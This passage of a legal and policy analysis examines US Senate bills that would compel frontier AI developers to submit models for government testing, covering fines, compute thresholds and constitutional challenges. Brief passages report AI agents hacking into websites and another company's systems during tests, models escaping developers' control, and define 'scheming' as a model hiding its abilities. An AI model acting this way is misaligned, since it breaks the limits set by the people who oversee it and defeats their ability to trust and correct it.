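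The Energy Department would mostly have helped with design. The Secretary of Energy would have helped write the red-teaming standards, and the department and NNSA would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. No laboratory would have had to test anything. That would have weakened the nuclear part of the evaluation, because the developer was to run the test itself and an uncleared company cannot hold a test set that contains Restricted Data. The office could have demanded the model and asked NNSA to run a secret test, but the sponsors did not expressly provide for this.

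The bill set a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly releasing a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited. It did not stop a developer from releasing a model while the review was still under way, although the Commerce Department could have imposed a waiting period by regulation. For other violations, the office could fine a company up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

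### Who would have to take part under S. 2938

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on September 29, 2025, that would have the Energy Department do the testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Romney used the same threshold, but Hawley and Blumenthal added no other conditions, so a model need not be general-purpose or show any dangerous ability.

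The duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. That includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so a company could have duties before its model exists. A startup that substantially modifies another company's open-weight model would have the same duties as the company that trained it.

Every covered developer must "participate in the program" and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the program needs. The bill's examples are the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. This goes much further than a subpoena for documents, because a laboratory with the weights could test the model without the developer's help, including on secret questions.

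A company that trains a model for commercial use and ignores the Secretary's request is in violation from that day, even if it never releases anything.

Another clause forbids anyone to deploy a covered system unless they are meeting these duties. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise give access to the system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing the weights. The definition covers a private trial with one customer and, read literally, handing the model to an outside safety tester.

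### What $1 million a day would cost

A violator must pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, or $365 million over a year. That minimum seems too low to hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the penalty as high enough to do so.

The minimum fine of $1 million a day would take 1 percent of revenue from a developer with $36.5 billion in yearly revenue, and about 0.7 percent from one with $50 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, takes in several times as much and would lose roughly a tenth of a percent. A startup with $500 million in yearly revenue would lose 73 percent.

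If releasing a new model brought in an extra $5 million a day, a large developer would profit by paying the minimum fine and releasing it anyway. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be far higher, but it gives no criteria for choosing the amount. It also doesn't name the official who imposes the fine or let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a release, as Romney's bill did. The fine would deter large companies much better if Congress tied it to revenue.

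### What the Energy Department would have to do

The Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would offer "standardized and classified testing" to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers and use methods at least as strong as those people are expected to use to get around a model's safeguards. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by third parties. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks found.

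Adverse incidents include loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", where a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The list does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by name, though weaponization surely covers them. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A laboratory can test whether a model will explain how a warhead works, but testing a model in isolation cannot show how many jobs it will eliminate.

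The bill defines loss of control so broadly that the term could become useless. The definition includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its operator asked for three would qualify. The department would have to decide which deviations matter without guidance from the bill.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan, based on the test results, for permanent federal oversight. If the program started on day 90, that would leave 270 days to obtain models, test them and write the plan. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, propose ways to monitor computer hardware and cloud use, and suggest any new agency or funding that oversight would need. The Secretary must update the plan every year.

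The program's staff would also have to develop options for government action if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". They would only write proposals, and Congress would have to act on them. Still, a developer might well hesitate to give its weights to a department that also plans how the government could take over the company.

The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the duties the bill imposes on developers have no end date. Read literally, the bill would bar developers in year eight from releasing a model without participating in a program that no longer existed. A court would be unlikely to enforce that, but the drafters could have avoided the question with one more sentence. The same problem arises in the first 90 days, because the duties have no delayed starting date.

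The sponsors also never mention the national laboratories or NNSA, so the Secretary would have to arrange any tests at the weapons laboratories through NNSA's administrator.

### No pass mark

The bill requires developers to participate in testing and hand over what the Secretary requests, but it sets no safety criteria and does not require government clearance. A developer may release a model even if the resulting report finds that it would help a terrorist. Several reporters nevertheless described the bill as release approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers could not release a model until it met "required safety criteria", and that the fine would apply to products operating without government clearance. Biometric Update also wrote of "pre-market approvals".

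The sponsors described their bill more accurately. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, describes developers submitting product information to the department before deploying a system. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later regulation.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
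| Who runs the tests | The developer, with a test the government designed | The Energy Department, with third parties where feasible |
| Effect of a bad result | The Commerce Department may forbid the release | The developer receives a report |
| Time limit on testing | 90 days for a review | None |
| Appeal | A second review and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | None |
| Company secrets | The office must write procedures to protect them | No provision |
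| Fine | At most $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Money | $50 million authorized | None authorized |

Because the bill sets no time limit, compulsory participation could turn into a requirement for release approval. Suppose a developer finishes a model, the department asks for the weights, and the developer delivers them two days later. Under the plain text, the developer is complying and can release the model the next day, before anyone has tested it. But suppose the department asks a week after the release for the complete training data, which takes a month to copy and transfer. The developer has arguably stopped complying. If so, it owes at least $1 million a day, and because selling access counts as deployment, it may have to cut off its customers until the data arrives.

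The department could also decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are over. The bill does not define participation, so the developer would have to sue under general administrative law to settle the question. A cautious company would wait for the department's permission even though no clause requires it. Coyle (2025) similarly wrote in *Review* that the bill does not let the department regulate developers, but that a duty to provide information, with a penalty attached, makes it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would grow into a real one.

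Use inside the company does not count as deployment, because the model stays in the developer's custody. A developer could have an untested model work on the company's code or run experiments with little supervision without breaking the ban. The Secretary could still demand the model for testing if the developer built it for commercial use, but the company could keep using it in the meantime. This gap has become more serious since the sponsors wrote the bill. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that had praised S. 2938 in 2025, signed a coalition letter to Senate leaders. The coalition called for examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally" and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter did not mention S. 2938.

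### Blackburn's Title VI

In 2026 Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a Senate bill whose full name spells out "TRUMP AMERICA AI". Title VI of the draft repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, including its threshold, duties, ban, minimum fine, deadlines, seven-year limit and clause on nationalization. The draft was a large shift toward compulsion for Blackburn, who had also sponsored the TEST AI Act, a pilot that imposed no requirements on companies.

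Her most important change was to leave the opening section of S. 2938 out of Title VI. That section states that the program exists to give Congress data for later decisions, so a developer could quote it in court to argue that the department may only collect information, not delay a release. Omitting it would slightly strengthen the department's case for making companies wait.

Title IX of the same bill would give CAISI a legal basis, in a subtitle on voluntary standards and testbeds. The bill would therefore give Commerce a voluntary testing center and Energy a compulsory program. Title VI does not mention CAISI or require the two programs to share tests, so a developer might have to prepare the same model twice.

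The draft's 17 titles cover age checks for chatbots, copyright, job losses, liability, state AI laws and the repeal of Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. That breadth lets senators trade one provision for another, but it also gives almost every technology company and many advocacy groups something to oppose.

### The argument for compulsion

Supporters point out that Congress knows little about these systems except what their developers choose to disclose. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed products to market without basic testing, and Hawley argued that testing would leave Congress and the public better informed. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that if AI might really surpass human intelligence, as Silicon Valley's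 innovators claim, Congress needs to get serious about federal oversight.

There is a good argument for requiring developers to participate in testing without requiring their models to pass. No agreed standard exists for how much help with a weapon is too much, or how often a model may deceive its operator. Requiring models to pass in 2025 would have forced the department to invent a standard before it had the evidence. Under S. 2938, the department would first test every covered model, including those from developers that would never volunteer, and Congress could set a standard afterward.

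*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that a year later the sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. The senators cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The incidents support the case for outside testing, but an evaluation program would not necessarily have prevented them. The bill's ban on deployment does not cover developers that run their own agents, and the bill does not require developers to fix what a test finds.

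Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who favors more oversight, has called pre-deployment testing important but insufficient and urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after release, according to Biometric Update. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines an adverse incident at length but does not require developers to report one. The Secretary could perhaps request incident records as information the program needs, but a direct duty to report would be simpler and would probably help Congress more than another round of red-teaming.

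### Whether a compute threshold can last

Lawmakers base thresholds on training compute because developers can count it and usually predict it before training starts. A threshold based on what a model can do would require someone to test the model before knowing whether the law covers it. Compute also roughly tracks ability, as Biometric Update noted. Crossing the threshold in S. 2938 leads only to a test, so the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 would face some cost and inconvenience but could keep the model on the market.

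The more serious errors are capable models that fall below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If this halved the requirement every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the program began would need less than 10^24 when it ended seven years later (10^26 / 2^7 ≈ 7.8 × 10^23). Its developer would have no obligations under the program, though the model was as capable as one the department had tested. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

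The threshold could also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross 10^26, including some whose models are far behind the frontier, and the department would have to test those models without extra money.

The bill defines "computing power" as the resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI, while its threshold counts what a developer used for training. It leaves unclear whether a developer must count failed runs or the computing used to generate training examples, which would matter to developers near the threshold.

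Hawley and Blumenthal foresaw some of these problems. Their bill lets the Secretary propose a new definition by rule, but the definition takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. That normally requires both chambers and the president's signature, the same process as amending the statute, and the bill has no fast track. Romney's bill had a similar weakness, since the Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to Congress every two years. Letting the Secretary adjust the number within limits would work better, though senators who distrust agencies would object that the department could then expand its own reach. The ATOMIC Act, a 2026 House bill that reuses much of this program for nuclear risks, would instead cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*.

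### Objections about delay, custody and the department itself

Companies would object first to delay, because developers update their models every few months and a rival could release one in the meantime. The sponsors can reply that the bill requires no waiting and covers every large developer equally. But without a required wait, a developer can release its model before the department has learned anything about it. Congress would do better to state explicitly whether developers must wait. A fixed testing period, after which the developer could release its model whatever the result, would give the laboratory time to work and the company a date to plan around.

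Custody of the weights is a harder problem. S. 2938 sets no security standard for the department's copies, no rule on when it must delete them and no limit on who else in government may receive them. Coyle warned that nothing would stop the department from sharing the material, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. Coyle is right about sharing within the government but overstates the risk from the act, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets that companies give them. The department might reply that it has guarded warhead designs for decades and probably protects its classified networks better than most companies do. It could also ask for less, since the bill allows it to request the weights but does not require it to. Still, collecting the weights of every leading model in one department would give foreign spies a single target. Companies may also challenge compelled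 transfer on constitutional grounds, chiefly as a taking of their property.

Biometric Update predicted that both industry and civil-liberties advocates would question whether an energy agency should hold this power, when Congress could create an independent commission. The department has the computers, clearances and nuclear expertise, but no special knowledge of labor markets or civil liberties, which the bill also requires it to examine. It also builds its own AI models. Supporters can answer that the department would only test and advise, and that it may recommend a different agency in its plan for permanent oversight. This argument is persuasive as long as the results have no direct legal effect on a company, but it would be much weaker if the department used open-ended requests to hold up releases.

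### Where S. 2938 stood in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, as Romney's had, and the sponsors were still asking for a vote a year later. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after the November election. Johnson did not want Congress to "smother American innovation". President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

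By the end of the month Hawley was also promoting penalties that would not depend on government testing. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported his plan to make companies liable for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly, and to let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes but failed to build reasonable safeguards.

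## Whether Congress can force a company to hand over its model

No court has ruled on a law that makes an AI company give the government an unreleased model, because Congress has never passed one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) would require developers to submit their models and would ban them from deploying a model if they do not comply. Courts would judge these two parts by different rules. Congress can probably require submission if it adds procedures that S. 2938 lacks. A power to block releases is harder to defend, mainly because of the First Amendment.

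### The commerce power and models not yet sold

Congress would rely on its constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. That power covers economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, even if nobody sells anything. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that Californians grew at home for their own medical use, because home growing as a whole could affect the national market.

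Congress has a stronger commerce power claim over a frontier developer than over a home gardener, because the developer buys chips and electricity and usually plans to sell its model nationwide. The developer's best counterargument relies on two cases. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, since that would force them into a market. A developer could argue that a model it keeps for its own research is not in any market.

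That argument is weak for a company already in the AI business, and events in 2026 weakened it further. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the AI law research group LawAI, describes how, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it never meant to release the main model involved. A purely academic model would be a closer case, but S. 2938 covers only systems meant for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

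### Inspections and review before compliance

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor turned away a federal workplace safety inspector, and the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. The agency could get one without suspecting a violation, by showing that it had picked the business under a neutral inspection plan.

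This lower standard applies only to real inspections. In 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an inspection warrant for a workplace immigration raid, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of*. A court could likewise refuse a warrant for AI testing if officials used the program to build criminal cases.

Inspectors need no warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without one. It held that such inspections require a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

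Supporters of compulsory testing could argue that frontier AI belongs among the closely regulated industries because it is dangerous. But the Court has been reluctant to expand that group. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* recounts that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years and refused to add hotels. Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* lists the four as liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Justice Scalia and two colleagues would have included hotels.

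The government could argue more easily that AI development is dangerous than that hotels are, but its argument from history would be weaker, since no government has routinely inspected AI developers. States have begun to regulate them, and the law firm Akerman estimates that an Illinois measure, SB 315, would cover perhaps a dozen companies. But state AI laws have mostly required reports and published safety plans, which are much less intrusive than unannounced inspections. Even an industry that a state already licenses and inspects may not count as closely regulated. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a dispute over a Kansas dog kennel back to the trial court to decide that question. It also revived the owner's claim that Kansas could not make him give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a license, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. A law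 that required developers to consent to searches before releasing a model would face the same claim.

Congress does not need the exception, because a demand for a copy of a model resembles a subpoena more than a raid. Courts enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate, asks for relevant material and does not impose an unreasonable burden. Under *Patel*, the recipient must also have a chance to object to a neutral decision maker before facing a penalty. The Supreme Court struck down the Los Angeles ordinance because a hotel owner who refused an officer's demand could face a $1,000 fine without that chance.

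S. 2938 also gives developers no way to get a ruling before fines accrue, so a developer that refused a request during a 60-day court challenge would owe at least $60 million if it lost. Congress could fix this by stopping the fines and requiring the company to preserve the model while a judge considers a prompt objection.

A judge would probably approve a request for the weights, since the laboratory cannot run the model without them. A company could more easily challenge a request for all the training data as too burdensome, especially if the laboratory only wants to ask the model about weapons. Indefinite access could also exceed what counts as an inspection. *Thompson v Wilson*, a brief by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, on a Maine rule for commercial lobstering, argues that *Burger* permits a limited search but not continuous surveillance. A laboratory that tests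 one version and then deletes it would have a stronger legal case than one with a permanent connection to a company's servers.

### Trade secrets and payment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. To register its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on them. If Monsanto submitted the data while the law promised secrecy, the agency's use of it to approve competitors' products could be a taking. Using data submitted later was not a taking, because the law by then told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data, and companies that applied had accepted those terms.

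AI companies have more at stake than most businesses because copyright and patents barely protect model weights. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights come out of a mathematical process and so lack the human authorship that copyright requires, while patents cover only sufficiently specific inventions. Publishing the weights would destroy their only protection, which is secrecy. Even a leak to one competitor could be ruinous because, as Salvador (2024) notes in *Certified Safe*, having a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained it, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

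The bills that would force companies to hand over their models would give them to the government, not the public, which makes the takings claim much weaker. Courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. A company that can still sell its model after a confidential test has lost little. The one case Musser found in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), involved a Massachusetts law that exposed cigarette ingredients to the public.

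Recent rulings have favored governments even when the law allows publication. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings challenge to an Oregon law that lets the state publish drug companies' trade secrets when it finds that publication is in the public interest. The industry asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) warned that governments were already citing the decision to demand proprietary information from "emerging industries".

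One of those industries is AI. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the summaries would reveal a trade secret. The company appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed skeptical of its case at the hearing on November 18. The case would offer little guidance on a demand for complete weights, which plainly are a trade secret.

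A developer's best precedent is probably *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a program that required raisin growers to give part of their crop to the government. The Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, however much value the owner keeps. It also rejected the argument that permission to sell raisins was a favor the government could trade for the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides, unlike raisins, are dangerous. A developer could argue that a copy of its weights is like the raisins, and that selling software is an ordinary business rather than a government favor.

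The government could answer that a developer would keep its model, unlike the growers, who lost their raisins. It could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court held that a California rule giving union organizers access to farms was a taking, but said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally would not be. The government seems to have the better argument if the test is short and takes place in a secure facility. Its argument would be less convincing if it kept the weights for years or used them to improve its own models.

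Drafters can either decline to promise secrecy or guarantee it. Under *Monsanto*, declining to promise it weakens a company's expectation that its secrets will be protected. Musser warns that scholars disagree on how far this works, and that some consider it an unconstitutional condition on the right to sell. The approach suits a law meant to inform the public. For a testing program, a firm promise of secrecy makes more sense because it keeps the company's loss small and makes officials less likely to face a legal claim.

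Congress should then provide payment if the government breaks the promise. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted a system that sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration before they reached a court. A company can normally also sue the United States for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and the *Monsanto* Court would not block a program while that remedy was available. A takings claim is therefore more likely to cost the government money than to stop the tests. A court might not treat theft by a foreign spy as a taking by the government, so a statute would have to make the government liable for it expressly.

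Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that a law is also more vulnerable to legal challenge when it covers models that companies built before they knew the rules. S. 2938's definition of a covered system has no exception for existing models.

### Whether weights and outputs are speech

Courts have given some computer code First Amendment protection. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that a mathematician's encryption source code was expression, partly because cryptographers use such code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court also treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted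 what the program did.

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model but not the weights. Engineers read and discuss the algorithms, but nobody reads a model's trillions of weights to learn an idea. The counterargument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a court cannot separate its function from its expression as it can with a DVD program.

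Model outputs are closer to ordinary speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as users' speech, and readers also have a right to receive information. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not decided either question.

A duty to submit a model might survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights and outputs are both speech. The company could still say what it likes and its users could still use the model, so it would have to argue that the duty compels it to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the government can generally require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants courts to limit that rule to advertising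 or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj notes that xAI's theory could also threaten routine financial, environmental and safety disclosures.

The judges in *Stolfi* split on how strictly to review reporting requirements. According to PhRMA (2026), the majority applied intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of review, to all reporting requirements about specific products. Judge Bea would have applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test, to the requirement that companies explain their pricing strategies. For AI, requiring a company to hand over weights and test logs is legally much safer than requiring it to write about whether its model threatens humanity. S. 2938 is fairly safe on this point because the Energy Department would write the risk report itself.

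Requiring a company to create a new version of its model is legally riskier than requiring it to hand over existing files. If testers required a version without refusal training, a company that didn't have one would have to make it. In 2016, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and Apple argued that writing code on government orders was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone, and no appeals court settled the question. Congress could avoid most of the problem by requiring only versions that developers already have, since many make a version without refusal training for their own tests.

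### When a ban on release becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A ban on releasing a model because it might someday help a terrorist would rarely meet that standard.

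Courts are somewhat more willing to uphold licensing systems, and the closest precedents concern films. In *Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to strike down a rule that exhibitors submit every film to city officials before showing it. Four years later, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Court threw out the conviction of an exhibitor who had shown a film without submitting it, because the state's system lacked safeguards. The Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it required prompt court review of the decision. Mark and Scher add clear standards to these requirements. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a rule that ignores content, such as a permit requirement for large gatherings in a park, needs fewer safeguards.

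The government would argue that S. 2938 is like the park permit. A developer that submits its model may release it whatever the laboratory thinks of its answers, so the ban punishes only a refusal to cooperate. But the bill sets no deadline, which weakens the comparison. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the Court struck down a licensing system for adult businesses partly because it had no effective time limit. Officials who disliked a model's political answers could use S. 2938's open-ended requests to delay its release.

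The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that worry more credible. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to LawAI, Judge Rita Lin in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. A neutral testing law would not protect officials who used it to retaliate.

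Romney's bill, S. 5616, would have let the Commerce Department forbid a model's release because of what the model could do. If the department had to judge the information in the model's answers, a court may apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think a rule against helping people with biological weapons could survive that test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training two terrorist groups in peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. They are less confident about a rule meant to keep AI systems from escaping human control, a danger that a court might find too speculative.

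In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court deferred to Congress on national security and upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. The justices relied on the danger of China collecting Americans' data, which has little to do with what users say. The ruling therefore supports a law aimed at stolen model weights or hacking more than one aimed at a model's answers.

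Developers would also argue that Congress could rely on voluntary testing, because the leading companies already let the government test their models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes this argument and warns that coercive power could subject models to political demands. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the center-left group Third Way, replies that a company can walk away from voluntary testing at any time. That is a good reason to require companies to submit their models, but it does not by itself justify blocking a release. To block releases, Congress would need evidence that companies had released dangerous models after bad test results.

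### Due process and delegation

The Fifth Amendment also guarantees due process. Congress may regulate an ordinary business for any rational reason, so a due process challenge would be about procedure. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how far added procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state when a developer gains a legal right to release its model, because the right to a hearing depends on having a legally protected interest at stake. Under S. 2938 a developer that complies may release its model at once, so an order to stop selling it would deprive the developer of something valuable.

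The law must also tell companies what it forbids. Because S. 2938 does not define participation, a court might refuse to let the Energy Department fine a company that in good faith thought handing over its files was enough. The size of the fine adds to the problem, since the Supreme Court objected in *Ex parte Young* (1908) to railroad laws with penalties so severe that companies dared not test the laws in court.

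Whether a fine is lawful can also depend on whether an agency or a court imposes it. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. The ruling may not apply to a company that refuses to submit a model, because refusal resembles a traditional fraud claim less closely, but Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the government to sue in federal court.

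A company cannot easily rebut the results of a secret test if it may not see the answer key. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, but not to the classified evidence. If a laboratory blocked a model because of its answers to nuclear questions, it would presumably owe the developer an unclassified summary. Letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence would make mistakes less likely.

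Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. Courts apply this requirement leniently. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for failing it since 1935, and it upheld a broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law requiring developers to submit models for tests of listed dangers would almost certainly meet the requirement. A law letting officials block any model they consider unsafe would be more vulnerable, though a First Amendment challenge to it would probably be stronger.

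### An agency acting without a clear statute

This analysis assumes that Congress passes a law. If the Energy Department instead demanded models under its existing subpoena or nuclear powers, a developer could first argue that those powers don't authorize the demand, and might never need to make a constitutional argument.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) push the power industry from coal to other sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. An agency that relied on a 1954 atomic energy law to demand models from every frontier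 developer would be making a claim much like the EPA's. A demand limited to suspected nuclear secrets would be easier to defend.

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also ended the courts' 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, so the department could not win just by offering a plausible reading.

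Agencies can still win in court when a national security statute covers their action. In Anthropic's other lawsuit, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from part of the Pentagon's supply chain, as LawAI recounts. The majority relied on a broad dictionary definition of "manipulate" and said that courts resolve ambiguities in such statutes in the government's favor. Judge Henderson dissented, and in October 2026 Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending. But that statute governs what the government buys, and an order about what a company may sell to everyone else needs different legal authority.

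The Commerce Department's export directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 is an example of government action without a testing statute. According to Sexton, the directive effectively suspended the model worldwide, without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Administrative law usually requires an agency to examine the evidence and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision, under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983).

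Ordinary procedure can also be too slow, even with a clear statute. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 for public comment and up to 90 for a second review. That is as much as 240 days, not counting drafting time, while S. 2938 gives the Secretary 90 days to start the program. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires another approval when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, and a program for a dozen frontier developers would just meet that threshold. Mark and Scher say this approval takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

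### Features that would help a law survive

A compulsory testing law would have the best chance in court if Congress included these features:

- **A clear grant of power.** The statute names the agency, says that it may require developers to submit models, and defines covered models by a measurable threshold. It applies to models that developers train after enactment.
- **A duty to submit that stands alone.** If Congress also wants a power to block releases, it puts that power in a separate section and states that the rest survives if a court strikes it down.
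- **Limited requests.** The agency asks in writing for the weights, the software to run them and any existing version without safeguards. It must justify requests for training data separately.
- **A judge before a fine.** A company can object in court within a few days and must preserve the model meanwhile. Fines do not build up during a prompt, good-faith challenge.
- **A fixed clock.** Testing ends after a set period, and the developer may then release the model unless a court orders otherwise. Thirty days would match the limit that Biden's 2024 memorandum set for NNSA's first evaluation of a model.
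- **A short list of dangers.** Testers look for help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the law bars them from judging a model's political views.
- **Secrecy with a remedy.** The laboratory may use the model only for testing and must delete it afterward, or test it on the company's premises. The government pays for leaks and misuse, through arbitration first and a court if that fails.
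- **Strict terms for any block.** The government goes to court promptly, carries the burden of proof and gives an unclassified account of its reasons. Sexton wants such orders to be temporary and reversible, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, would add a way for Congress to override them.
- **Faster rulemaking.** Congress exempts the first testing rules from the Paperwork Reduction Act and lets them take effect before public comment, with a deadline for the agency to respond to comments and revise them.

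## November 2025 to 2026: the Genesis Mission and the spending limit on the nuclear weapons agency

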